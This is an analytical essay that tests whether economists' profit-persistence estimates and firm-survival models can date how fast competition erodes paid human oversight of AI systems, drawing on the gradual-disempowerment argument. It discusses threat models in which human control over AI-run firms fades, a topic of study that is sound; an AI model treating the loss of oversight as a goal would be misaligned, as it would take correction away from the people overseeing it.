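# Using profit persistence estimates to predict how fast costly human oversight is competed away

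## The forecast and the studies it draws on

Profit persistence is the tendency of unusually high or low company profits to last from one year into the next. Economists have measured it since the 1970s, mostly to find out how well competition works. Where rivals can enter a market freely and copy profitable practices, a firm's profit rate should not stay far above or below the ordinary rate for long. The measurements cover thousands of firms in dozens of countries and show how fast unusual profits disappear, expressed as the fraction lost in a year.

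Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence expect competition to wear away human oversight, meaning the paid human work that reviews, approves or can stop what an AI system does for a firm. They argue that human checks take time and money, so a firm that employs people to do them has higher costs than a rival that lets the AI run without them. Competition will then either drive the firm out of the market or push it to stop paying for oversight. These writers have no estimate of how fast this will happen. A forecaster who accepts their argument needs one, and might hope to get it from the profit studies.

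### The claim about firms

In the best-known version of the argument, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. On their account, economies and governments have served people fairly well because they could not run without people. Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, that dependence ends, and whoever runs an institution comes under pressure to involve fewer humans. A company that keeps strict human oversight, for example, competes at a disadvantage against companies that hand their decisions to AI.

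Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) keep the claim in *Position*, the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. According to its lay summary, those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", but *Position* gives no more specific timing. The longer paper contains one dated forecast, a window from 2030 to 2050 quoted from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and no estimate of how long a firm with oversight can hold out. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), co-author David Duvenaud estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will have been destroyed by 2100, and thought that a long and fairly comfortable period might come first. These forecasts are for civilisation as a whole, and an insurance company or a software firm could lose its human reviewers decades earlier or keep them throughout.

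The argument assumes that oversight has a positive net cost, meaning that a firm spends more on it than it recovers through prevented losses and extra revenue. A reviewer who catches an expensive mistake saves the firm money, and some customers will pay more for checked work. If these benefits match or exceed what the firm spends on oversight, rivals without oversight have no advantage and the argument does not apply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect a positive net cost. Firms keep the gains from automation while other people bear part of any catastrophic loss, so deploying AI without verification can be rational for a firm even where it is bad for everyone else. This is a theoretical point about incentives and does not establish the size of the net cost.

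*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, treats the erosion of oversight over companies as "just a matter of time", again without a date. In its account, the timing depends on technology, because corporate boards and other human overseers remain essential as long as humans are better than machines, or at least competitive with them, at some tasks, including monitoring. A forecaster therefore has to add the time until AI is good enough that a human check costs the firm more than it returns to the time competition then takes to remove that check. Profit data could inform only the second estimate.

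Tom Davidson questions whether the pressure is strong. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he complains that the discussion is too abstract and asks for concrete thinking about "the actual strength of the selection pressure". He was writing about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, and he doubts they would compete so hard that they lost control, but his request applies equally to ordinary firms. He concedes that a human owner of such a firm could compete by letting AI systems earn as much as possible with no oversight, and still keep the money. Oversight could therefore disappear from a whole industry while humans still owned every firm in it, so a date for the end of oversight would not tell us when human ownership ends.

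In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out forces that would hinder it, such as political mobilisation, open conflict, or countries moving at different speeds. He does not estimate how large these forces are, so a forecaster has no figure to subtract for them. Historical profit data already reflect some of this resistance, since the firms operated under regulators, courts and unions, but they don't include any resistance that AI in particular might provoke.

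### Three meanings of "competed away"

An insurer might use an AI system to settle claims and have staff approve every large payout, while its rivals have no such staff. The insurer may lose market share as customers move to cheaper policies, leaving the same staff to approve payouts on a shrinking book of business. It may close, which would end its oversight. Or it may survive and drop oversight, perhaps in a single budget round, with its market share unchanged.

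Loss of share and closure are between-firm change, in which an industry's average practice shifts because some firms grow and others shrink. Dropping oversight is within-firm change, in which the average shifts because firms alter what they do. There is no reason to expect the two to happen at the same speed. A board can end a review procedure in a quarter, while a firm can shrink for years without closing. The evidence that markets move share towards more efficient firms is also weaker than one might expect from the argument.

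Kulveit and colleagues predict both what firms will do and which firms will be left. In their lay summary, they write that decision-makers "at all levels" will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will be displaced. Presumably, many firms will give in because they fear displacement. But if most give in early, few will ever be displaced, and a forecast based on lost market share will predict the decline of human oversight much too late.

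*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners. Nearly all of them agreed that the current default is a "human in the loop", who directly controls what the system does. Many expected a move to a "human on the loop", who supervises without controlling each step. One participant from the energy industry spoke of building up confidence in a system and then being able to "incrementally release the human". This participant cited trust in the technology and did not mention cheaper rivals. A participant in defence surveillance expected no such loosening, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the system can do. The interviews record what practitioners expect, not what firms have done. A person on the loop still counts as human oversight in the sense used here, so the expected change would reduce oversight without ending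 it.

Oversight can also fail while the firm is still paying for it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on earlier research into automation, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems wears down the capacities that reliable oversight requires, including judgement and practised skill. If they are right, the insurer's staff could go on approving payouts but catch fewer problems each year. This decline would not show up in market shares or payrolls, and a forecast of when firms stop paying for oversight would miss it.

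### What persistence studies measure

The economist Dennis Mueller began this line of research with an article in 1977. *The persistence of profits above the norm* (Mueller 2010, dated by its online edition) sets out his hypothesis, which treats profits and losses as signals. High profits show that customers want more of something than firms supply at the long-run competitive price, and losses show the reverse. Money and people should move towards the profits and away from the losses until returns are equal. Returns never quite become equal, because each year brings new surprises. But if the market responds to the signals, every firm's profit rate should be heading for a common level, and the differences between firms in any one year should be short-run deviations from that level.

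To test this, Mueller split a firm's profit rate into parts. Eklund and Lappi (2018), in *Product regulations and persistence of profits*, give the split in this form, with the label for the individual firm left out here:

π(t) = c + p + s(t)

Here π(t) is the firm's profit rate in year t, for instance its profit as a percentage of its assets. The competitive return, c, is the same for every firm. The letter p stands for the permanent profit difference, which belongs to one firm and which competition does not erode. The last term, s(t), is the temporary part: a lucky year, a short lead over rivals, a product that failed. The method then assumes that the temporary part fades by a constant proportion:

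s(t) = λ s(t−1) + error

The persistence coefficient λ (lambda) is the fraction of the temporary part of last year's profit that remains this year. It lies between zero and one, and the closer it is to zero, the faster unusual profits disappear. The adjustment speed is one minus λ. The error term represents the current year's new shock.

Nobody can look up p or s(t) in a company's accounts. But s(t) is what remains of profit after subtracting c and p, and putting that into the second equation leaves one that contains only profit rates:

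π(t) = α + λ π(t−1) + error

The constant α (alpha) equals (c + p)(1 − λ). An economist with a run of a firm's annual accounts can estimate α and λ by regressing each year's profit rate on the previous year's. Without further shocks, the firm's profit rate would settle at α/(1 − λ), or c + p, where this year's rate equals last year's.

Most studies first subtract the average profit rate of all firms in the same year. This removes the effect of booms and slumps and turns π into abnormal profit, which can be negative. It also removes c, so α/(1 − λ) becomes the permanent profit difference. The studies therefore compare each firm with the average firm, not with a perfectly competitive one, and cannot show whether the average firm earns more than the competitive return.

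In an invented example, α is 1 percentage point and λ is 0.5, so the permanent profit difference is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 points. A firm that starts 10 points above the average is 6 points above it the next year, then 4, 3 and 2.5, approaching 2. The temporary part of the difference starts at 8 points and halves each year. If the same firm starts 10 points below the average, it moves to −4, −1, 0.5 and 1.25, approaching the same 2 points. λ sets the speed of adjustment in both directions, although the causes differ. New rivals pull high profits down, whereas a firm in trouble has to cut costs, change its management or find better products.

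The reason last year's profit should determine this year's is open to interpretation. Paul Geroski proposed in 1990 that profits depend on the threat of entry by new rivals, and that this threat depends on how profitable the market was the year before. Combining the two relations produces the equation above. But the data don't include the threat of entry, and later economists have criticised this interpretation. It is safer to treat λ as a summary of everything that moves profits back towards their long-run level.

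The study by Eklund and Lappi is a fair example of modern work. They used the accounts of about 19,000 listed companies in 30 OECD countries from 1998 to 2013, which gave about 157,800 annual observations. They measured profit as return on assets minus the yearly average and left out observations with a return below −25%, reasoning that such firms often have someone covering their losses. They report that earlier research usually puts λ at 0.50 or less and finds many firms whose permanent profit difference is not zero. This contradicts Mueller's hypothesis that profits converge to a single common level, even though temporary profits do fade.

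### From profit data to a date

Persistence coefficients appeal to forecasters because they are among the few long-run measurements of how hard competition presses on firms. They seem to measure the pressure whose strength Davidson wanted to know. Economists have estimated much the same equation for the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Turkey, and groups of European and emerging economies, and one line of algebra converts λ into a number of years.

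If λ, the measure of short-run persistence, tracked the strength of competition, then regulation that shields firms from rivals should raise it. Eklund and Lappi found that stricter product-market regulation went with larger permanent profit differences, but they found no significant effect on short-run persistence. Even the first result was not robust for barriers to entrepreneurship, the part of the index most closely related to the entry of new firms. They caution that sixteen years may be too short to capture profit dynamics fully, but the lack of a significant effect on λ is still a reason to hesitate before using it to forecast how fast oversight is competed away.

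No published work seems to convert a persistence coefficient into a date for the end of oversight. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) comes closest, with a simulation of tasks passing from humans to AI between 2025 and 2045. It uses replicator dynamics, a tool from evolutionary game theory in which the option with the higher payoff spreads at a rate that depends on the size of its lead. Routine work passes to AI quickly. For complex work, the payoff to AI starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 per period, against a constant 1.2 for humans, so humans stay ahead throughout and the automated share falls from 5% to below 1%. The dates follow from those payoffs and from a sensitivity parameter that sets the pace, all of which are assumed, whereas a forecaster would want to estimate the pace from data. The simulation also models only tasks and includes no firms that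 could lose customers or close.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, analyse the speed of selection formally, but the competitors in their model are lineages of AI systems, families that share the same weights and infrastructure. They ask when behaviour that helps humans survives among these lineages. Their model does not include profit rates or give a calendar date for the loss of oversight in firms.

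The calculations in the following sections therefore have no published precedent to check them against. Their inputs, including the persistence coefficients and the costs of oversight, come from published sources, which are cited where the inputs are used.

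## Choosing a persistence estimate and converting it to a half-life

The half-life follows from the equation for the temporary part of profit. Without new shocks, λ times the original amount remains after one year and λ² times after two. After n years the remainder is

s(n) = λⁿ s(0)

The half-life is the value of n at which half the original amount remains, so λⁿ = 0.5. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln λ = ln 0.5, and therefore

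half-life = ln 0.5 / ln λ

A λ of 0.5 gives a half-life of exactly one year. With a λ of 0.62, the half-life is 1.45 years, and a temporary profit of 8 percentage points would shrink to about 5 points after one year and 3 after two. Using 0.1 instead of 0.5 as the remaining fraction in the formula gives the time until only a tenth of the profit remains, which is always about 3.3 half-lives.

The same increase in λ lengthens the half-life more when λ is high. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 adds less than two months, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about three and a half years. An error in a high estimate therefore distorts a forecast much more than the same error in a low one. Half-lives below one year also need some caution, because companies report annual accounts and nobody in this literature observes profits fading from month to month.

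### Published estimates

Most of the older estimates for rich countries are close together. *Corporate Profitability and the Dynamics of Competition in Emerging Markets* (Glen, Lee and Singh, 2002) collects them for comparison with its own results and gives their average λ as 0.46. The list includes estimates for large European firms from *The Persistence of Profits* (Geroski and Jacquemin, 1988), which are 0.49 for the United Kingdom and 0.41 for both France and West Germany. Studies of Canada and Japan from around 1990 gave 0.43 and 0.47.

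Mueller's 1990 estimate for the United States, 0.18, is the outlier and may not be a sound basis for a forecast. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the “Very” Long Run*, reports an average of 0.49 for Mueller's 1986 book, which covered the same years, 1950 to 1972. Gschwandtner points out that the book measured profits relative to the general level, whereas the 1990 study used each firm's plain return on capital. The book's measure is closer to abnormal profit as defined here, and its λ implies a half-life more than twice as long.

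Estimates from large samples of listed companies disagree more. Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, found that American firms' profitability moves about 38% of the way back to its mean each year, so λ is about 0.62. Gschwandtner and Hauser (2016), in *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns*, also studied listed American firms but estimated λ separately for each firm, using ten years of accounts at a time. Their average λ was 0.35 and the median was 0.39.

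The lowest of the modern estimates, a λ of about 0.24, has to be calculated from Eklund and Lappi's results. They let λ vary with the strictness of regulation, so their printed coefficients, 0.21 to 0.28, apply to a hypothetical country that scores zero on the regulation index. All four versions of their main regression give a λ of about 0.24 at the average score in their sample.

Little evidence supports a λ as high as 0.80. Puziak (2017), in *The Persistence of Abnormal Returns*, puts most results for developed countries between 0.2 and 0.6, but mentions a 2015 report by the organisation Growth Analysis, which found values from 0.42 to 0.89 across 33 OECD countries.

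| λ | Half-life (years) | Years until a tenth remains | Nearest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Mueller's 1990 study: United States, 1950–72, 551 firms |
| 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Eklund and Lappi: 30 OECD countries, 1998–2013, about 19,000 listed firms |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 2.2 | Gschwandtner and Hauser: United States, 1963–2006, 1,860 listed firms |
| 0.41 | 0.8 | 2.6 | Geroski and Jacquemin: France, 1965–82, 55 firms; West Germany, 1961–81, 28 firms |
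| 0.50 | 1.0 | 3.3 | Geroski and Jacquemin: United Kingdom, 1947–77, 51 firms |
| 0.62 | 1.5 | 4.8 | Fama and French: United States, 32 years, more than 2,000 listed firms |
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 10.3 | Upper part of the Growth Analysis range: 33 OECD countries |

All of these samples end before firms began to use generative AI. A more recent paper, *Modeling Market Expectations of Profitability Mean Reversion* (2025), reviews the finance literature and places most estimates of reversion between 25% and 50% a year. Those rates correspond to a λ of 0.50 to 0.75 and a half-life of 1.0 to 2.4 years, noticeably longer than most half-lives in the table. The paper also argues that partial adjustment models, the type Fama and French used, make reversion look faster than it is, which would make their λ of 0.62 too low.

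*The State of UK Competition Report April 2022* (2022) provides a newer measure for the United Kingdom, the share of the ten most profitable firms in each industry that were already in the top ten three years earlier. That share had risen on two measures of profit and fallen back to its pre-2008 level on another. A ranking does not convert into a λ, but the figures give no clear sign that profits have started to fade faster.

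### Firms that closed

Most persistence studies include only firms that survived the whole period, but a forecast about oversight also needs evidence on firms that might not survive. Gschwandtner's study of the very long run is useful because it covers survivors and non-survivors. It starts from the 500 largest American manufacturers of 1950 and compares 85 that survived to 1999 with 72 that did not.

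The survivors had an average λ of 0.34. For the firms that left, Gschwandtner gives 0.19 in the text and 0.23 in a table, without explaining the difference. The half-lives are just under eight months for survivors and five to six months for firms that left, so a sample of only survivors overstates the half-life. The effect is small, however: weighting the two groups by their number of firms, and using 0.23 for those that left, lowers λ to 0.29 and shortens the half-life by about a month.

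Even this gap may overstate the difference. λ is negative when a firm's profits swing from one side of their long-run level to the other, and this was true of 19% of the firms that left but only 7% of survivors. When Gschwandtner ignored the signs, the averages were 0.31 and 0.37. The firms that left also had shorter records, which lowers an estimated λ for purely statistical reasons. Most of them disappeared through mergers, some after years of good profits, so they are a poor proxy for firms that rivals drove out.

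At the start, the least profitable third of these firms were 37% below the economy-wide profit level, and they were heading for 41% below it, so a short half-life did not mean recovery for them either.

Gschwandtner also removed every firm whose profits showed no statistically detectable tendency to return to a fixed level. That left out about 40% of the usable survivors and most of the firms that had closed or merged. This probably lowered λ, because the test tends to exclude the firms whose profits fade most slowly. She reports that the results for all 187 original survivors were not substantially different, but doesn't say whether the same is true of the firms that had closed or merged.

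### The length of the record

The number of years per firm matters more. A regression on a short series underestimates λ, and therefore the half-life, because it must also estimate the firm's long-run profit level from those few years, and temporary ups and downs shift that estimate. By a standard approximation, the shortfall in λ is (1 + 3λ)/T, where T is the number of years. If the true λ is 0.5, the estimate averages about 0.45 with fifty years of data, 0.38 with twenty and 0.25 with ten.

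The approximation partly explains why two studies of listed American firms differ so much. Gschwandtner and Hauser's average of 0.35 comes from ten-year windows. Correcting it gives a λ of about 0.65 and a half-life of 1.6 years, close to Fama and French's result. The formula is rough for a series this short, so the agreement is weak evidence, but it suggests that 0.35 is too low. The same correction raises Geroski and Jacquemin's three averages, which come from records of 18 to 29 years, to between 0.53 and 0.58.

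Glen and colleagues faced this problem when they compared 339 firms in seven developing countries with firms in rich countries, which had longer records. The average λ was 0.27 in the developing countries and 0.46 in the rich ones. Correcting for short records narrowed this gap but did not close it. Glen and colleagues also cite Goddard and Wilson, who worked on British data and argue that the usual methods understate λ considerably.

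Persistence estimates from short periods can produce meaningless half-lives. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US*, divided 1950–99 into four overlapping periods of about twenty years and let firms enter and leave the sample between them. The average λ was 0.22 for 1950–72, 0.18 for 1960–80, 0.02 for 1970–90 and 0.04 for 1980–99. Taken literally, the last two averages imply that half of an unusual profit disappeared in nine to eleven weeks. But 43% of the firms in the third period and 36% in the fourth had a negative λ, which she thinks could reflect more volatile profits after 1980. These negative values offset the positive values of other firms, so the average does not measure how fast any firm's profits faded.

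### One λ for each firm or one for all

When each firm's record is short, an economist can pool the firms and estimate one λ for all of them. But some firms are always more profitable than others. If the regression doesn't account for these permanent differences, they show up as temporary profits that fade very slowly, and the estimated half-life is too long.

In Puziak's data on 5,303 Polish manufacturers, the correlation between firms' profit rates in 2006 and 2007 was 0.59. If 0.59 were the annual persistence rate λ, the correlation between 2006 and 2014 should have been below 0.02, but it was 0.17. Much of what looks like slow fading from one year to the next must therefore be lasting differences between firms.

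The usual remedy is to give every firm its own constant, a method called fixed effects. With short records, this again biases λ downward (Nickell bias) and makes the half-life too short. Eklund and Lappi tried to remove the bias with the generalised method of moments (GMM), which uses profits from earlier years to correct the estimate. A successful correction should raise λ, but at the average level of regulation their GMM and fixed-effects regressions both give about 0.24. Econometricians regard a GMM estimate no higher than the fixed-effects one as a warning that the correction may have failed, so 0.24 is probably too low despite the very large sample.

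Averaging separate estimates hides how much firms differ. Suppose one firm has a λ of 0.2 and another 0.8. After three years, 26% of the two firms' temporary profits would remain, nearly all of it at the second firm, but a forecast using the average λ of 0.5 would give only 12.5%. The half-life calculated from an average λ is therefore too short for a varied group. In Gschwandtner and Hauser's sample, the standard deviation of λ was 0.35, as large as the mean, although sampling error in ten-year records must account for part of that spread.

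### Low profits and cost differences

A single λ implies that profits return to the average at the same speed from above and below. Fama and French found that profitability returns to its mean faster from below, and *Oscillate Wildly*, a Bank of England paper on company profits, concludes that high profitability lasts longer than low profitability in every industry it covers. A firm whose oversight costs more than it brings in will tend to have below-average profits, so an estimate that averages over both sides probably gives too long a half-life for such a firm.

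Another result from Glen and colleagues points the other way. They divided profitability into the profit margin on sales and the ratio of capital to output. In South Korea, the average λ was 0.37 for margins and 0.53 for the capital-output ratio, and the average for the ratio was also higher in the other countries. One reading is that advantages in efficiency outlast advantages in market power. Doing without oversight is an advantage in efficiency, so the profit gap it creates might close more slowly than ordinary profit differences. Glen and colleagues are cautious about this reading because a firm's capital may simply change less from year to year than its profits do.

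Persistence also varies by country and over time. Eklund and Lappi, in *Persistence of profits in the EU*, found some of the highest persistence in the Czech Republic and Greece and some of the lowest in the United Kingdom. *Tracing the dynamics of competition*, which uses very long records for more than a hundred American firms, shows that λ itself changes over time. A good estimate for the right country is a better basis for a forecast than an international average, but it still describes competition in the period it was estimated from.

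### Publication bias

In *Successful in the Long Run*, Hirsch (2018) analysed 36 papers on profit persistence using a meta-regression, which relates the results of studies to how they were carried out. The papers point to moderate persistence. Hirsch also found publication bias, above all in favour of results that show profits persisting and so contradict the textbook model of perfect competition. Estimates near zero are less likely to have been published, so the published average is too high. The estimates also differed significantly by country (developing or developed), statistical method and period, which fits the pattern described above.

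### A range for the forecast

A λ between 0.35 and 0.75 seems defensible, with 0.5 as the central value. This gives a half-life of about one year, with a range of eight months to 2.4 years.

A reasonable central value is 0.5, a little above the older rich-country average of 0.46. Correcting that average for the short length of the records, about twenty years, would raise it to around 0.6. Allowing for publication bias, the absence of failed firms and the faster recovery of low profits would lower it again. The value of 0.5 is a compromise between these adjustments, which are too uncertain to justify a second decimal place.

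The lower end of the range, 0.35, excludes Mueller's estimate of 0.18 because his own book gives a much higher figure for the same years. It also excludes Eklund and Lappi's 0.24 because of the doubt about their correction. A reader who trusts the 0.24 can use it with little effect on the results, since the shortest half-life only falls from eight months to six.

The upper end makes more difference. An upper end of 0.75 is safer than Fama and French's 0.62, because their type of model may exaggerate the speed of reversion and the 2025 review gives 0.75 as the top of the range for most estimates. The Growth Analysis maximum of 0.89 would mean a half-life of almost six years. Because it is the top of one report's range rather than an average, it is better used as a stress test than in the main forecast.

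## Deciding what the half-life does and does not date

With a λ of 0.62, half of a temporary abnormal profit disappears in about 1.5 years. λ describes how the effects of one unusual year fade, but a firm pays for oversight every year, so the half-life does not imply that competition will remove human oversight within a few years.

### A one-year cost and a standing cost

Suppose oversight has a net cost of 3 points of return on assets, so a firm with $100 million of assets earns $3 million a year less than it would without oversight. If the firm paid for oversight in only one year, the cost would enter the persistence equation through the error term. Profit would be 3 points lower that year, 1.9 points lower the next and 1.2 points lower the year after, and the half-life would correctly describe the recovery.

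Paying every year lowers the constant α. The firm's profit rate settles at α/(1 − λ), so if the cost takes 3(1 − λ) off α, which is 1.14 points here, the new level is

(α − 3(1 − λ))/(1 − λ) = α/(1 − λ) − 3

The size of the reduction does not depend on λ, and the reduction has no half-life. With λ at either end of the range chosen in the previous section, 0.35 or 0.75, the firm would still settle 3 points lower and stay there for as long as it kept paying for oversight.

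The half-life is useful when firms begin on equal terms. Imagine an industry in which every firm pays for oversight and prices cover the cost. One rival drops it, and its return rises to 3 points above normal (the average across all industries). The rival then cuts its prices to win customers, the other firms have to match them, and its advantage erodes at the usual pace. If all the firms have similar sales for their size, each price cut lowers the returns of the firms with oversight by as much as it lowers the rival's.

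| Years since the rival dropped oversight | Rival's return compared with normal (points) | Return of firms with oversight compared with normal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| 5 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

The rival stays 3 points ahead of the other firms in every row, but its lead over the rest of the economy fades. As it fades, the penalty for keeping oversight grows, reaching half its full size after 1.5 years and nine-tenths after 4.8 years. After three years, firms with oversight would be 2.9 points below normal if λ were 0.35, and 1.7 points below if it were 0.75.

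### How long a firm can stay below normal

The table gives the timing of the penalty but not of the firm's response to it. A shortfall of 3 points is not large by ordinary business standards. Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, studied 498 American companies outside banking that stayed in their data from 1980 to 2012. The median return before interest and tax was 9.5% of assets, and yearly results differed from it by 5.8 points on average. According to the curve they fitted to these results, about 30% were more than 3 points below the median.

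Moving that curve down by 3 points would raise the frequency of operating losses from about one year in ten to one in six. Many firms could survive that, although these companies had all lasted 33 years and were probably sturdier than most. One of them, Comprehensive Care, had a negative median return over the whole period and did not file for bankruptcy until 2020.

Evidence from Europe suggests that the speed at which profits move is a poor guide to how long unprofitable firms last. Chen, Higson and colleagues (2010), in *Equity Markets, Financial Integration and Competitive Convergence*, sorted listed companies in seven EU countries into thirds by profitability and followed them between 1980 and 2007. A company's chance of being in the same third a year later was very similar in all seven countries. But of the companies that started in the bottom third, about 40% had disappeared from the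 data after fifteen years in Germany, compared with 70% in the United Kingdom and around 60% in the other five countries. The British exit rate was also the highest after one year, at 9% against 5–7% elsewhere.

Few of these exits may have been business failures. Among British companies that left the data in 1980, 61% had been bought and 25% had gone bankrupt. For the United States, Mundt and colleagues cite an estimate that bankruptcy and liquidation account for only 8% of corporate deaths. A low-profit firm with oversight may therefore be more likely to be bought than to close, and the buyer can keep the business and drop the oversight.

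### Price cuts, copying and entry

The table assumes that the rival's advantage erodes through price cuts, but profit data show only that abnormal profits shrink. Chen and colleagues list entry, imitation, acquisition and bankruptcy as pressures that could cause this. Which of them is responsible matters a great deal for oversight.

Price cuts alone could erode the rival's profit without removing any oversight. After ten years, every other firm could still have its reviewers, though it would earn less and might be looking for savings.

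If other firms copy the rival, the half-life does date the disappearance of oversight. Suppose that they see its higher profit and drop oversight too, that all firms are the same size, and that prices stay the same. The rival's abnormal profit, measured against the industry average, is then 3 points multiplied by the share of firms that still pay for oversight. A fall from 3 points to 1.9 in the first year means that 38% of firms have stopped paying, and after three years only 24% still pay.

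Even then, the forecaster would need a λ measured against the right average. Most persistence studies compare firms with the average across many industries. If all the firms in one industry drop oversight and keep their prices, they all become more profitable than that average, and the rival's abnormal profit hardly falls. The studies would show high persistence in an industry where oversight was disappearing quickly.

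The textbook mechanism is entry by firms that, as Gschwandtner notes, offer similar products at lower cost. The extra supply pushes prices down, so established firms with oversight suffer the same penalty as in the table. The industry's average practice also changes, because the newcomers have no reviewers. The size of this between-firm change depends on the newcomers' market share, which profit rates do not show.

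A λ of 0.62 therefore means that nearly all established firms could still have oversight after three years, or only a quarter of them could. More precise estimates of λ would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about the mechanism. Forecasters would instead need evidence on prices, entry and what firms do with their reviewers.

### Firms that can pay indefinitely

Some firms have a permanent profit difference large enough to cover the cost of oversight. A firm whose return would settle 5 points above normal without oversight and 2 points above normal with it can keep paying for oversight as long as the difference lasts. Its owners may decide to stop giving up 3 points of return every year, but rivals do not force them to.

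Loyal customers are one possible source of such a difference. In *Distortions in firm selection*, Landini (2016) calls market advantages that come from peculiarities in the demand for a firm's product "competitive rents". These rents let a firm sustain its profit whatever its internal efficiency, and Landini suggests they may explain evidence that markets select only weakly for productivity. Oversight that brings in no extra revenue counts as inefficiency in this sense, so a firm with strong rents could afford it.

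Permanent differences in profit are common among large, old companies. In *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, Cable and Gschwandtner (2004) analysed 156 American manufacturers that survived from 1950 to 1999. They first used the standard persistence equation to test whether each firm's long-run profit level differed significantly from the average. It did for 73 firms (just under 47%), with 39 above the average and 34 below.

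The second method, structural time series analysis, separates a firm's profits into a slowly changing trend, cycles and short-run noise. It tests whether the trend was above or below the average at the end of the period. By this method, 108 firms (nearly 70%) had not converged, with 55 above the average and 53 below.

The two methods gave different results for four firms in ten. One of these firms, American Home Products, shows why the word "permanent" should be read loosely. Its excess profits rose gradually for forty years, then reversed sharply in the 1990s. The standard equation weights every year equally and placed the firm permanently above the average. The second method gives more weight to recent years when a firm's fortunes change quickly, and placed it significantly below. In 1990, a forecaster would have had good reason to think the company could afford oversight indefinitely.

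Between 22% and 34% of firms in the sample, depending on the method, had long-run profits significantly below normal, yet all of them had survived for fifty years. Large companies can therefore earn below-normal profits for decades, but the sample cannot show how often such firms survive because it excludes those that low profits had closed.

*Evolution of the largest US corporations 1950-2000* supports a more cautious figure. It divides the history of the 500 largest companies of 1950, plus later entrants, into seven samples, and in each at least 23% of firms did not converge to the norm. The samples overlap with Cable and Gschwandtner's, so the result is not independent confirmation.

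A permanent difference in profits would cover the cost of oversight only if it were large enough. The firms that the second method placed above the average had long-run profits about 63% higher than average. If the average firm earns 5% on its assets, the difference is 3.2 percentage points, barely enough to pay for oversight in the example. If the average firm earns 8%, the difference is 5 points.

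Permanent profit differences between firms can grow even as temporary profits fade faster. In Gschwandtner's four periods of American data, the average λ fell almost to zero while the permanent differences widened. Among the third of firms with the highest initial profits, the average long-run profit level rose from 15% above the norm in 1950–72 to 70% above it in 1980–99. For the third with the lowest initial profits, it fell from 34% below to 84% below. Her later λ values are unreliable, but a forecaster who looked only at λ would have concluded that high-profit firms were losing their protection.

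Mundt and colleagues dispute that long-lived firms differ permanently in profitability. They tested whether each of their 498 companies' yearly returns could have come from the same distribution as everyone else's. They could not reject this in nearly all cases, and found only nine clear exceptions. Two of the nine were trusts whose businesses were largely sheltered from competition. Differences between shorter-lived firms did persist for more than twenty years after entry. *Gibrat's Law Redux* (Mundt, Milaković and Alfarano, 2014), an earlier paper on a similar group of long-lived firms, concluded that firms share one long-run profit rate and differ only in how quickly they return to it. Large, diversified and capital-intensive firms were the slowest.

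If this is right, no firm can count on staying above the common rate of profit, and one that pays for oversight must save the money elsewhere or remain below that rate. But the test in the 2020 paper could easily miss differences of the size that matters here, because it had only 33 yearly returns per firm and these varied widely. With the spread that Mundt and colleagues report and a λ of 0.62, the standard error of one firm's average return is roughly 3 points, as large as the cost of oversight in the example. Cable and Gschwandtner had fifty years of data for each firm, which makes their finding of lasting differences somewhat more persuasive, though their sample was smaller and included only manufacturers.

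### Survival without maximum profit

The expectation that competition removes costly practices resembles an older argument, usually associated with Milton Friedman, that firms must maximise profits or go out of business. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) examined that argument mathematically and reached almost the opposite conclusion.

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average. The earnings go into a reserve, the owners take payouts from it, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero. They define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the market interest rate.

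The policy that maximises profit in this sense sets a ceiling on the reserve. The owners take nothing until the reserve exceeds the ceiling, then take out the excess at once, because another dollar left in the firm would be worth less to them than a dollar in hand. Each time the reserve is full, there is some chance that losses will empty it before it fills up again, and given unlimited time this is certain to happen. This gives the theorem that a profit-maximising firm fails with probability one and that the expected time until it fails is finite.

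A firm that pays out less may survive for ever. If average yearly earnings are m, their variance is v, the initial reserve is y and the owners take a constant amount w each year, then

probability of survival = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/v)

as long as m is greater than w. Otherwise the probability is zero. Take an invented firm with average earnings of $8 million, a standard deviation of $10 million, a reserve of $50 million and payouts of $4 million. Its chance of surviving for ever is 98%. Oversight at $3 million a year reduces average earnings to $5 million and the chance of survival to 63%. If the owners accept payouts of $1 million, the chance goes back to 98%. If they insist on $5 million or more, it is zero.

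Dutta and Radner also explain why investors would finance firms that do not maximise profits. As long as firms differ in productivity, the best ones can offer investors the going rate of return and still have money left over, which some will use to build up reserves. As new firms keep arriving, profit maximisers eventually make up a negligible fraction of existing firms.

The theorem is only partly reassuring about oversight. It shows that competition need not eliminate a firm for failing to maximise profits, but the survivors in the model sacrifice payouts to build reserves, whereas oversight with a positive net cost uses money that could have gone into the reserve. Dutta and Radner note that the result depends on defining profit as payouts. If profit means earnings, as in the evolutionary models of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, the market does select fully rational profit maximisers.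 Such oversight reduces earnings, so the theorem does not show that firms can keep it and survive.

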